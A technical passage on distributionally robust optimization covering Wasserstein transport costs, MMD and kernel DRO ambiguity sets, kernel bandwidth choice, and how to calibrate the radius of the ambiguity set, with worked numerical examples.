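The remedy is to divide each feature by the size of a plausible shift in it before measuring distance. The standard deviation is a common default, but it measures how much people differ from each other, which may be only weakly related to how much a measurement could drift. If a feature cannot change, such as a date of birth taken from an official record, any change in it should count as an infinite distance, which removes its coefficient from the penalty in a linear model.

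Correlated features need one more adjustment. Chen and colleagues allow Mahalanobis costs, $(z-z')^\top M(z-z')$, where the matrix $M$ can reflect both scale and correlation. Take two temperature sensors with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, and let $M$ be the inverse of their covariance matrix. Raising both readings by one unit then has a transport cost of 1.05, while raising one and lowering the other has a cost of 20. This choice of $M$ is sensible if the modeler fears a warmer season, but not if the fear is that one sensor will fail, because it assigns a high cost to that shift.

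The transport cost must also cover label changes. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, study fault diagnosis across industrial sites whose operators label faults inconsistently. They set the transport cost to the distance between features plus a fixed amount $c$ if the label changes. At order 1 and radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary can then change at most a fraction $\varepsilon/c$ of the labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $c = 5$, that is 2 percent. A modeler who has audited some labels can choose $c$ so that this limit matches the error rate found, though any feature changes use up part of the same radius.

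In the convex program of Hernandez and colleagues, each record has one constraint for its recorded label and one for every alternative label. The constraints for alternative labels subtract a penalty $\lambda c$ from the loss. In binary logistic regression, flipping the label of a point with margin $m$ raises its loss by exactly $m$, so the adversary gains from a flip only if $m>\lambda c$. The adversary therefore flips the labels of points that the model classifies correctly and most confidently, and a small $c$ discourages confident predictions. For a linear model without an intercept, the adversary never gains from a flip if $c$ is at least the length of the longest feature vector. The labels are then effectively fixed, even though $c$ is finite.

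Euclidean distance between pixel values suits sensor noise and deliberate small perturbations, but it is a poor measure of changes in position, viewpoint or lighting. For example, take a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Shifting the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, a distance of 6.3. Erasing it changes only 20 pixels, a distance of 4.5. An adversary allowed to make the harmless shift is therefore also allowed to erase the line. A distance between features extracted by another network may do better, and modelers can also learn a distance from data.

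### How a bad cost reveals itself

The most direct check is to look at the moved points that the inner search produces. Negative ages, fractional categories or images that look like static mean that the cost or the limits of the data space allow impossible changes. A few points that moved extremely far suggest that the order is too low for the loss. It also helps to add up the movement by feature. If one feature accounts for nearly all of it, and nobody expects that feature to shift most, the scaling is probably wrong.

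A second check uses pairs of examples known to need the same prediction, such as scans of one patient from two machines. The distance within each pair should be small compared with the distance between examples that need different predictions. If two scans of one patient are farther apart than scans of a healthy and a sick patient, no radius will work. A ball large enough to cover the change of machine for every scan also lets the adversary turn healthy scans into sick ones while keeping their labels, and the model can then limit its worst-case loss only by making its predictions nearly constant.

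The trained models also give evidence about the transport cost. If retraining after a change of units changes the predictions, even with the radius converted wherever a single conversion is possible, the cost depends on an arbitrary convention. Predictions that stay the same at every radius indicate that the penalty does not depend on the model, as in the newsvendor problem. If the model becomes almost constant at a radius too small to cover a shift already on record, the modeler should check whether the cost makes that shift look more distant than it is before reducing the radius.

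## Training against an MMD ball

For KL and Wasserstein balls, the dual is a search over one multiplier. For an MMD ball, it is a search over functions in the RKHS, which modelers usually solve only approximately. They can bound the worst-case risk from above, restrict the adversary to the training points, or impose the dual's conditions at a finite sample of points. The upper bound never underestimates the worst-case risk, but the other two methods can.

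### A bound from the norm of the loss

If the loss $\ell$ lies in the RKHS, its expectation under $Q$ is the inner product of $\ell$ with the mean embedding $\mu_Q$. For every $Q$ in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell]=\langle \ell,\ \mu_Q-\mu_{\hat P}\rangle\ \le\ \|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}\,\|\mu_Q-\mu_{\hat P}\|_{\mathcal H}\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

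This is the bound that Staib and Jegelka prove: the worst-case risk is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+\varepsilon\,\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

The MMD formula resembles the order-1 Wasserstein formula, with the RKHS norm in place of the steepest slope. But it usually somewhat overestimates the worst-case expected loss, whereas the Wasserstein formula is exact for convex losses on an unrestricted data space.

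The slack arises because the function that would attain the bound, $\mu_{\hat P}+\varepsilon\,\ell/\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}$, belongs to the RKHS but need not be the mean embedding of any distribution. For the four-point dataset, consider a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 and the loss $\ell(z)=k(3,z)$, a bump with a maximum of 1 at position 3. The loss has norm 1 and averages 0.438 over the four points, so the bound at radius 0.1 is 0.538. The function that attains it, $\mu_{\hat P}+0.1\,k(3,\cdot)$, embeds the original four points plus an extra mass of 0.1 at position 3, for a total mass of 1.1. An adversary has to choose a distribution with total mass 1, so any mass it adds at position 3 must come from somewhere else.

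The slack grows with the radius. At radius 0.8 the bound is 1.24, although this loss never exceeds 1.

### A penalty on the loss instead of the model

Training against the bound means minimizing the average loss plus $\varepsilon\|\ell_\theta\|_{\mathcal H}$, where $\ell_\theta$ is the loss as a function of the data. This resembles kernel ridge regression, but ridge regression penalizes the squared norm $\|f\|^2_{\mathcal H}$ of the model $f$ instead of the norm of the loss. A model that predicts every label perfectly has zero loss everywhere, so its loss has norm zero no matter how rough the model is. Ridge regression still penalizes that model and pulls it toward the zero function.

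The norm of the loss is hard to compute in general. Staib and Jegelka manage it for squared loss with a Gaussian kernel, on the assumption that every label equals $h(x)$ for some fixed function $h$ in the RKHS. The loss is then $(f-h)^2$, a function of the input $x$ alone. The square of a Gaussian bump of bandwidth $\sigma$ is a bump of bandwidth $\sigma/\sqrt2$, so the loss belongs to the RKHS of a narrower kernel, and that kernel must also define the ball. They prove that $\|fg\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}\le\|f\|_\sigma\|g\|_\sigma$ for any $f$ and $g$ in the original RKHS. Expanding the square then gives

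$$\|(f-h)^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}\ \le\ \|f^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}+\|h^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}+2\,\|f\|_\sigma\|h\|_\sigma.$$

Training cannot change $h$, but it can keep both $\|f\|$ and $\|f^2\|$ small. For a model $f=\sum_i a_i\,k_\sigma(x_i,\cdot)$, computing $\|f\|^2$ takes about $n^2$ operations. The norm of $f^2$ follows from

$$\|f^2\|^2_{\sigma/\sqrt2}=\operatorname{tr}\big((DK)^4\big),$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the coefficients $a_i$ and $K$ is the kernel matrix for bandwidth $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. This takes about $n^3$ operations. The new penalty is milder on functions with many separate features. If $f$ consists of $m$ bumps of height 1, all far apart, then $\|f\|^2=m$ but $\|f^2\|$ is only $\sqrt m$.

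Staib and Jegelka compared the penalties $\|f\|^2$ and $\|f^2\|$ on synthetic regression data with one input variable. The target was $k(1,\cdot)-k(-1,\cdot)$ with kernel bandwidth 1, and the inputs came from a standard normal distribution. The easy setting had 1,000 training points and label noise of variance 0.01, and the hard one had 100 points and noise of variance 1. They fitted each model by minimizing squared error plus a multiple of one of the penalties. With a well-tuned multiple, the $\|f^2\|$ penalty gave a lower error on the full population in both settings. Its error also rose more slowly when the multiple was too small.

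The experiment tested protection against overfitting, not distribution shift, because the training points came from the same population on which the error was measured. The setup also favored the theory, since the target lay in the RKHS.

### Restricting the adversary to the training points

When the norm of the loss cannot be computed, Staib and Jegelka restrict the adversary to reweighting the training points. The new weights are $w_i=1/n+v_i$, where the changes $v_i$ sum to zero. The squared MMD is then $v^\top Kv$, with $K_{ij}=k(z_i,z_j)$, and the adversary maximizes $\sum_i v_i\ell_i$ subject to $v^\top Kv\le\varepsilon^2$.

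If we ignore the requirement that weights be nonnegative, Lagrange multipliers give the best change as a multiple of $K^{-1}(\ell-c\mathbf 1)$, where $\ell$ is now the vector of training losses, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $c=\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\ell\,/\,\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1$. The highest expected loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\varepsilon\sqrt{(\ell-c\mathbf 1)^\top K^{-1}(\ell-c\mathbf 1)}.$$

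As the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel shrinks to zero, $K$ approaches the identity matrix. When $K$ is the identity, the restricted MMD ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the chi-square ball of radius $n\varepsilon^2$. For the four-point dataset with loss equal to position, $c$ is then 1.5 and the square root is $\sqrt5$. At radius 0.224, the worst-case risk is 2.0 and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The weights and the standard-deviation penalty are the same as for the chi-square ball of radius 0.2 earlier.

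At bandwidth 1 and the same radius, the worst-case risk is again 2.00, but the weights are 0.04, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.46. The point at 2 now has less weight than the point at 1, even though the loss at 2 is higher, which never happens under a KL ball. The adversary moves 0.21 of the mass from 0 to 3 and 0.13 from 2 to 1. The second move lowers the expected loss, but it partly cancels the change that the first move makes to the smooth curve representing the distribution, so the first move can be larger.

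The formula is valid as long as all the weights it implies are nonnegative. At bandwidth 1, this holds up to a radius of about 0.27. At larger radii the weight at 0 would be negative, so the adversary's problem needs a numerical solver for a linear objective with one quadratic constraint. Keeping the nonnegativity constraints also makes training convex for convex losses, as with KL, whereas the closed-form penalty generally does not preserve convexity.

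The restricted value is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the full ball. Sliding all four points right by 0.6 gives a distribution at MMD 0.218, inside the ball of radius 0.224, and its average loss is 2.1. The restricted adversary cannot move the points, so the method, like KL, does not account for new cases.

The kernel matrix does not change during training, so a program can factorize it once in about $n^3$ operations, after which each update of the weights takes about $n^2$. Memory is often the tighter limit, since the matrix for 100,000 points takes 80 gigabytes in double precision. Duplicate points make the matrix impossible to invert, and near-duplicates make the weights unstable. Adding a small constant to the diagonal fixes both problems but slightly shrinks the set of weights the adversary can choose from.

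### Kernel DRO

*Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the exact dual. It looks for a constant $f_0$ and a function $f$ in the RKHS whose sum lies on or above the loss everywhere:

$$\min_{f_0,\,f}\ \ f_0+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \ell(z)\le f_0+f(z)\ \text{ for all } z.$$

This is an upper bound because, for any $Q$ in the ball, the expected loss is at most $f_0+\mathbb E_Q[f]$, and $\mathbb E_Q[f]$ exceeds the training average of $f$ by at most $\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$, by the same argument as the norm bound. The paper proves equality on a closed and bounded data space when the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The loss need not belong to the RKHS.

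If it does belong, choosing $f=\ell$ and $f_0=0$ gives the norm bound. Choosing $f=0$ and setting $f_0$ to the highest possible loss gives that loss as the bound. The dual value is therefore never larger than either bound. For the bump loss at radius 0.8, the dual gives 1, while the norm bound is 1.24. At radius 0.1, the dual value lies between 0.511, the value for an adversary restricted to the four points, and the norm bound of 0.538.

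The optimal $f_0+f$ touches the loss wherever the worst-case distribution puts mass. A plot of the two curves therefore shows which outcomes drive the worst-case risk.

The constraint must hold for all $z$, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. The usual solution is to impose it only at $M$ sampled points. This is equivalent to restricting the adversary to those points, so the reported risk can be too low. If the sample consists only of the training points, this is the previous method with nonnegative weights.

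A counterexample in the paper shows that imposing the constraint only at the data points can severely understate the worst-case risk. The data consist of a single point at 0, the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth $\sqrt2$, and the radius is $\sqrt{2-2/e}$, or about 1.12. The loss is $\max(|\theta+z|-1,\,0)$. With the constraint imposed only at 0, the reported worst-case risk at $\theta=0$ is zero. But a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 2 has an MMD of 0.56 from the data and an expected loss of 0.5. Moving all the mass to 2 raises the expected loss to 1 and stays within the radius.

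Enforcing the constraints only at the training points comes with no guarantee, but it can still help in practice. The paper's test with gradually shifted data, described earlier, used a system of linear equations whose matrix depends on an uncertain number, with 10 training values of that number. In that test, this shortcut remained moderately more robust than ERM.

The extra points can be synthetic, such as points on a grid or small perturbations of training points. They do not need correct labels, because the constraint only requires $f_0+f$ to lie above the loss at those points, whereas ordinary data augmentation would fit the model to the labels.

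### How large a sample of constraints

For the sampled problem, $f$ needs only one bump at each training point and one at each sampled point. This gives $n+M$ coefficients and a kernel matrix with $(n+M)^2$ entries. The problem is convex if the loss is convex in the parameters. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work in a related problem by row generation, which starts with few constraints and adds those that the current solution violates.

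In the scenario approach that Kuhn and colleagues describe, the modeler draws constraint points at random from a chosen distribution and solves the resulting convex problem. With enough draws, there is high confidence that the solution satisfies the constraint everywhere except on a set with small probability under the sampling distribution. This guarantee requires more draws than variables, which is impossible if every draw adds its own coefficient to $f$. In an MMD ball, the adversary can also move mass into the region that the sample missed, even if that region is small.

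Random features solve the first problem by replacing $f$ with a weighted sum of a fixed number of random cosine functions that approximate the kernel, so the number of variables no longer depends on the sample size. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses them to train neural networks. Each step draws a minibatch and a set of candidate points, then updates the model, $f$, and $f_0$ by gradient descent, with a limit on the average violation of the constraint.

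The paper tested this on images of handwritten zeros and ones, using a small network, 500 random features and 3,000 candidate points, each within 0.5 per pixel of a training image. The resulting network made fewer errors on perturbed images than one trained by ERM, and it lost little accuracy on clean ones. Adversarial training was more robust to large perturbations but did worst on clean images. An image has 784 pixels, so 3,000 points cover almost none of the permitted region. The dual value at the end of training therefore does not certify robustness, and the evidence for it is the test error.

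The same dual works with other centers. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) centers the MMD ball on a Bayesian model's predictive distribution instead of the empirical distribution. MMD requires only samples from the center, so the dual can average over samples from the model instead of over training points.

### Losses outside the RKHS

The norm bound excludes some common losses. Zeng and Lam point out that the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel on any region with an interior contains no nonzero polynomial. This rules out the loss in the running example, $\ell(z)=z$. It also rules out squared error $(y-f(x))^2$ when the label $y$ can vary for a fixed input $x$, because the loss is then a polynomial in $y$. Staib and Jegelka's regression result avoids this problem only because the label is a fixed function of the input.

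One reply is that Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are universal, meaning that on a closed and bounded region their RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous one. If $g$ in the RKHS is within $\eta$ of the loss everywhere, then $f=g$ and $f_0=\eta$ satisfy the constraint of the dual, and the worst-case risk is at most the average loss plus $2\eta+\varepsilon\|g\|_{\mathcal H}$. Closer approximations lower $\eta$, but their norms may grow without limit. For a class of smooth losses, Zeng and Lam use an error bound proportional to $(\log R)^{-d/16}$, where $R$ is the largest norm allowed and $d$ is the number of variables. With 16 variables, halving this bound requires squaring $R$.

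Another option is to choose a kernel that fits the loss. With the kernel $(1+xy)^2$, the loss $z^2$ has norm 1, so the worst-case risk for the four-point dataset is at most $3.5+\varepsilon$. This bound is attained if points can lie anywhere on the real line, because the adversary can spread them until the mean square rises by $\varepsilon$ without changing the mean. The drawback is that the ball becomes a moment set, which constrains only the first two moments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that kernel balls can reduce to moment sets.

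Adding a Gaussian kernel to the polynomial one removes this drawback. The squared distance under the summed kernel is the sum of the two kernels' squared distances, so two different distributions can no longer be at distance zero. The loss $z^2$ still has norm at most 1, and the bound of $3.5+\varepsilon$ still holds.

### Contamination and infinite risk

For bounded kernels and unbounded losses, the problem goes deeper than the norm bound. A contamination of the data replaces a fraction $\delta$ of the mass with an arbitrary distribution $R$. Mean embeddings are averages, so

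$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(\hat P,\ (1-\delta)\hat P+\delta R\big)=\delta\,\|\mu_R-\mu_{\hat P}\|_{\mathcal H}\ \le\ 2\kappa\delta,$$

where $\kappa^2$ is an upper bound on $k(z,z)$. An MMD ball of radius $2\kappa\delta$ therefore contains every contamination of size $\delta$, as Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, observe. A Gaussian kernel has $\kappa=1$, so a ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary put at least 5 percent of the mass anywhere at all.

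For the four-point dataset with loss equal to position, putting 5 percent of the mass at 1,000 gives an expected loss of 51.4, and putting it at a million gives about 50,000. On the whole line, the worst-case risk over an MMD ball is infinite at every positive radius, whereas an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 gives 1.6. The norm bound does not apply because the loss is unbounded, while a bounded kernel generates only bounded functions, with $|f(z)|\le\kappa\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ for every $f$ in the RKHS.

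Limiting the data space makes the risk finite but dependent on the limit, as with a Wasserstein ball. With positions between 0 and 100, the same 5 percent gives a risk of at least 6.4. Sampling the constraints hides an infinite risk, because the computed risk is finite for any sample. On an unbounded space, the computed risk can keep rising as larger samples include more extreme points.

The limits need checking against data. Chen, Berrett and colleagues give an example in which every data point has one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0. With ten or more coordinates, a box that extends three standard deviations from the mean in each direction contains none of the points. They instead use held-out data to choose a region that, with high probability, contains a stated share of the true distribution, and they bound the loss outside it separately.

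### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth determines which changes to the data count as small in MMD. The table shows the MMD between the four-point dataset and each of the three altered versions from earlier, at three bandwidths.

| Shift | Average loss | $\sigma=0.01$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.246 | 0.005 |
| Move the point at 3 to 3.1 | 1.525 | 0.354 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
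| Move the point at 3 to 100 | 25.75 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.217 |

If the bandwidth is too small, every pair of distinct points counts as completely different. A move of 0.1 then uses as much of the radius as a move of 97, so the MMD no longer reflects how far apart points are, which was the reason to prefer it to KL. At $\sigma=0.01$, the MMD from the data is 0.496 for the uniform distribution between 0 and 3 and 0.508 for the uniform distribution between 100 and 103. A ball large enough to include the first, which is a harmless spreading of the data, almost has to include the second.

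If the bandwidth is too large, the kernel treats all the data points as nearly identical, and the MMD depends almost entirely on the mean. For example, moving the inner two points to the ends, so that half the mass lies at 0 and half at 3, leaves the mean at 1.5. The MMD from the original data is 0.376 at bandwidth 1 but only 0.00009 at bandwidth 100. With such a large bandwidth, any ball large enough to include a small change in the mean also includes drastic changes in shape. Changing the bandwidth also changes which distributions lie within a given radius, so the radius has to be chosen again.

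The bandwidth also affects the norm of the loss. A Gaussian bump of height 1 and width 1 on the line has norm 1 when the kernel's bandwidth is also 1. The norm is 2.7 at a bandwidth of 0.1 and 1.9 at 1.4. It is infinite at $\sqrt2$ or above, because the bump is then too sharp to belong to the kernel's function space. A modeler who uses the norm bound therefore needs a kernel no smoother than the loss, even if the expected shift suggests a larger bandwidth.

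The median heuristic, a common default, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of data points. Zeng and Lam use it in their experiments, as does *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For the four points it gives 1.5. The heuristic usually avoids both extremes, but it measures how far apart the data are, which may have little to do with how far they will shift or how quickly the loss changes. It helps to compute the MMD for a recorded shift and for one that the ball should exclude, then choose a bandwidth at which the first is clearly smaller.

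### Kernels for strings and graphs

MMD balls also work for data without coordinates, such as text, DNA sequences or molecules, because a kernel only has to give a similarity score for each pair of objects. A simple string kernel counts shared substrings. For example, "cat" contains the letter pairs *ca* and *at*, while "cart" contains *ca*, *ar* and *rt*. They share one pair, *ca*, which gives a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2\cdot3}$, or 0.41, after scaling so that each string has similarity 1 with itself. Graph kernels count shared paths, walks or small subgraphs.

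The features that the kernel counts determine which changes the adversary can make without increasing the MMD. The strings "aaba" and "abaa" contain the same adjacent pairs of letters, so a kernel that counts pairs puts them at distance zero, and the adversary can replace one with the other at any radius. A kernel that counts walks on unlabeled graphs also puts a ring of six nodes at distance zero from two separate triangles. If the model's loss differs between such objects, the modeler needs a kernel that counts longer substrings or larger subgraphs.

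The kernel-matrix formula applies unchanged to these data, since it uses only similarities between training objects. Kernel DRO also needs candidate objects at which to impose its constraint. Random strings are mostly nonsense and random graphs are rarely valid molecules, so small edits to the training objects are usually better candidates. The adversary can then use only the kinds of edits that the modeler included.

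## Choosing the radius

The training methods above take the radius as given. How to choose it depends on whether the deployment distribution will differ from the training distribution. If the two are the same, the ball only has to allow for sampling error, and its radius should shrink as the sample grows. If they differ, the radius must match the size of that difference. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) notes that work on domain adaptation and adversarial learning keeps the radius fixed as the sample size changes.

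A radius chosen for sampling error can be far too small to cover a distribution shift. With 1,000 records, a standard KL radius for sampling error is 0.00135 (derived below). A ball of that radius allows a group that makes up 10 percent of the data to grow to about 11.6 percent. For the group to double to 20 percent, the ball needs the radius of 0.044 found earlier, which is 33 times as large.

### Radii that cover the true distribution

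When the ball contains the true distribution $P$, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true expected loss. If the ball contains $P$ with at least 95 percent probability over the draw of the training sample, the bound holds with at least that probability for all models at once, including the one that training selects, however many candidates there were. The radius needed for this coverage depends on how far a sample of size $n$ typically lies from the distribution that produced it.

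For MMD the calculation is short. Let $\kappa^2$ be an upper bound on $k(z,z)$. The mean embedding of the sample is an average of $n$ independent functions with norm at most $\kappa$, so its expected distance from the embedding of $P$ is at most $\kappa/\sqrt n$. Replacing one data point changes the MMD by at most $2\kappa/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound for quantities that no single data point can change much, then shows that the MMD exceeds its expected value by more than $\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Adding the two parts gives the radius that Zeng and Lam use:

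$$\eta=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

For $\kappa=1$, $n=1{,}000$ and 95 percent confidence, the radius is 0.109. Quadrupling the data halves the radius, and the formula does not depend on the number of variables. The guarantee is not useful for very small samples. For the four-point dataset, the formula gives a radius of 1.72, which is more than $\sqrt2$, the largest possible MMD under a Gaussian kernel, so the ball contains every distribution.

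The Wasserstein radius shrinks much more slowly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that $P$ has light tails, meaning that $\mathbb E[e^{\|z\|^a}]$ is finite for some $a>1$. For data with $d>2$ variables and a large enough sample, their order-1 radius is

$$\varepsilon=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/d},$$

where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the tails and the dimension. Halving the radius therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues point out that no better analysis can remove this curse of dimensionality, because the rate is essentially the best possible.

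A sample leaves large gaps in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The locations within $r$ of a data point fill a volume of at most $(2r)^{10}$, so only a small part of the cube can be close to any of 1,000 points. Wherever those points lie, a random location is on average at least 0.228 from the nearest one. Moving the mass of the uniform distribution to the sample therefore requires an average distance of at least 0.228, which makes $W_1$ between them at least 0.228. With 1,024,000 points, the lower bound is still 0.114.

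Coverage is a stronger condition than the guarantee needs. Requiring it would rule out KL for any continuous data, because a KL ball around the sample never covers a continuous distribution, as shown earlier.

### Calibrating a KL ball to a confidence bound

What the user wants is an upper bound on one number, the true expected loss. For a fixed model, the central limit theorem gives an approximate upper confidence limit of $m+z\sqrt{V/n}$, where $m$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the losses in the sample and $z$ is the normal quantile, 1.645 for a one-sided 95 percent limit. The worst-case risk over a small KL ball is approximately $m+\sqrt{2rV}$. The two agree when

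$$r=\frac{z^2}{2n},$$

which gives 0.00135 for $n=1{,}000$. If the 1,000 records consist of 250 copies of each of the four points, the average loss is 1.5 and the worst-case risk is 1.558. The radius falls as $1/n$, but the amount added to the average loss depends on $\sqrt r$ and so falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) obtains the same radius for the likelihood ball, which reverses the arguments of KL. The proof shows how the ball can give a valid bound even when it excludes the true distribution $P$. Lam considers all weights $w_i$ on the training points with $-2\sum_i\log(nw_i)\le\chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is a quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For a fixed model, the lowest and highest average losses under these weights form an interval. This interval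 contains the true expected loss exactly when some permitted reweighting of the sample has that average loss. The ball therefore only needs to contain a distribution with the same expected loss as $P$, and this single constraint gives one degree of freedom however many variables the data have.

Lam's constraint corresponds to a divergence radius of $\chi^2/(2n)$. For a two-sided 95 percent interval, the $\chi^2$ quantile is 3.84, so the radius for 1,000 records is 0.0019. Kuhn and colleagues omit the factor of 2 and give the radius as $\chi^2/n$, which would make the interval about 41 percent too wide.

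These results are asymptotic, so they may not hold with only four data points, and they require independent records and a loss with finite variance. Lam restricts the adversary to the training points, whereas the full likelihood ball also lets it put up to $1-e^{-r}$ of the mass, about 0.14 percent here, on the worst possible outcome, which matters if the loss there is very large. Lam also proves, under regularity conditions, that the same radius gives an asymptotically exact confidence interval for the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can achieve. The trained model's own expected loss may be higher. The difference is usually small for a model with few parameters and a large sample, but there is no such assurance for a large neural network.

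The optimality result of Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn for the likelihood ball, described earlier, instead keeps $r$ fixed while $n$ grows and requires the chance of underestimation to decay at the exponential rate $e^{-rn}$. Kuhn and colleagues point out that with a fixed radius, the prediction does not converge to the true expected loss. They add that Bennouna and Van Parys restored convergence in 2021 by requiring a slower decay.

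The exponential rate is a poor guide to the radius for a 95 percent bound because it describes how fast the probability of underestimation falls for very large samples and ignores the factors multiplying the exponential. At $r=0.00135$ and $n=1{,}000$, $e^{-rn}$ is 0.26, but the actual chance of underestimation is about 5 percent.

### When a smaller Wasserstein radius is enough

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) likewise notes that, for Wasserstein balls, coverage of the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantee, and that the smallest adequate radius often shrinks much faster than the radius needed for coverage as the sample size grows.

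Gao describes a series of papers by Blanchet and colleagues that replace coverage with the weaker requirement that the ball contain some distribution under which the truly best model is optimal. When estimating a mean by minimizing squared error, the best answer is the true mean, which is optimal under every distribution with that mean. The nearest such distribution is the sample shifted so that its average equals the true mean. The distance is therefore the error of the sample mean, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. For data with the same variance as the four points, 1.25, and $n=1{,}000$, a radius of 0.069 is enough with 95 percent confidence. Blanchet and colleagues show that the order $n^{-1/2}$ holds more generally, but their analysis lets the sample grow while the dimension stays fixed, so it gives no guarantee for a particular sample size.

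Gao supplies one. The result needs a condition on the true distribution called a transportation-information inequality: for some constant $\tau$,

$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}\quad\text{for every }Q.$$

This holds at order 1 exactly when $\mathbb E[e^{a\|z\|^2}]$ is finite for some $a>0$, so the tails can be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The condition is stricter at order 2.

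A short argument shows why this helps, for one model whose loss has steepest slope $L$. For the sample average to fall short of the true expected loss by $g$, the sample must look as if it came from some $Q$ whose expected loss is lower by at least $g$. The chance of this is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$ for the $Q$ with the smallest divergence. But a difference of $g$ in expected loss requires $W_1(Q,P)\ge g/L$, and the inequality then requires $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\ge g^2/(\tau L^2)$. Setting the probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $g$ gives

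$$\mathbb E_P[\ell]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+L\sqrt{\frac{\tau\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The last term is the order-1 Wasserstein penalty, with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$.

Extending the bound to every model in a class increases the radius. With 100 candidates, $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(100/\delta)$, and at 95 percent confidence the radius grows by a factor of 1.6. For a smooth class with $k$ parameters, Gao's radius is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ up to logarithms. It depends on the number of parameters instead of the dimension of the data, which is better for a small model and worse for a large network. A finer analysis removes some or all of this dependence in several of Gao's examples. The worst-case risk is then an upper bound on the true risk, up to a remainder of order $1/n$. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the losses also need a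 bounded slope that reaches its steepest value far from the data, and for order 2 they need a gradient that changes gradually.

These constants still give a conservative radius. If the data lie in an interval of length 3, Gao gives $\tau=18$, and the radius for a single model with 1,000 records is 0.23. For the records at 0, 1, 2 and 3 with loss equal to position, a radius of 0.058 is enough to reproduce the ordinary 95 percent confidence limit.

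Kuhn and colleagues describe a framework by Blanchet and Shapiro that covers other rates. If a Wasserstein radius shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, robust training behaves like ERM in large samples. At $n^{-1/2}$, the added penalty is comparable to the sampling noise. If the radius shrinks more slowly, as the coverage radius does above two dimensions, the shape of the ball affects the result more than the noise does. For KL, the penalty is comparable to the noise when the radius shrinks at rate $1/n$, because its effect depends on the square root of the radius.

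### Zeng and Lam's bound on excess risk

A valid upper bound does not show that the model is good, since a ball containing every distribution also gives one. Statisticians therefore study excess risk, the difference between the trained model's true expected loss and that of the best model in the class. Coverage has an advantage over the smaller radii for this purpose.

Write $R(f)$ for the true expected loss of a model $f$ and $\overline R(f)$ for its worst-case risk. Let $f^*$ be the best model and $\hat f$ the robust one. Zeng and Lam split the excess risk into three parts:

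$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)=\big[R(\hat f)-\overline R(\hat f)\big]+\big[\overline R(\hat f)-\overline R(f^*)\big]+\big[\overline R(f^*)-R(f^*)\big].$$

1. If the ball contains $P$, then $R(\hat f)-\overline R(\hat f)$ is at most zero, because the worst-case risk is an upper bound.
2. $\overline R(\hat f)-\overline R(f^*)$ is at most zero, because $\hat f$ minimizes the worst-case risk.
3. The excess risk is therefore at most $\overline R(f^*)-R(f^*)$, which involves only the best model.

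The probability of an excess risk above $\epsilon$ is therefore at most the probability that the ball does not contain $P$, plus the probability, given that it does, that $\overline R(f^*)-R(f^*)$ exceeds $\epsilon$. For ERM, the same split leaves the difference between the true and sample losses of the selected model. Since the selection depends on the data, the usual proof has to bound that difference for every model in the class.

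For MMD, $P$ and every other distribution in the ball are within $\eta$ of the sample, and so within $2\eta$ of each other. The gap is therefore at most $2\eta$ times the RKHS norm of the best model's loss. For Wasserstein distance, the bound uses the steepest slope of that loss instead of its norm. In the table, $\ell^*$ is the best model's loss and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure.

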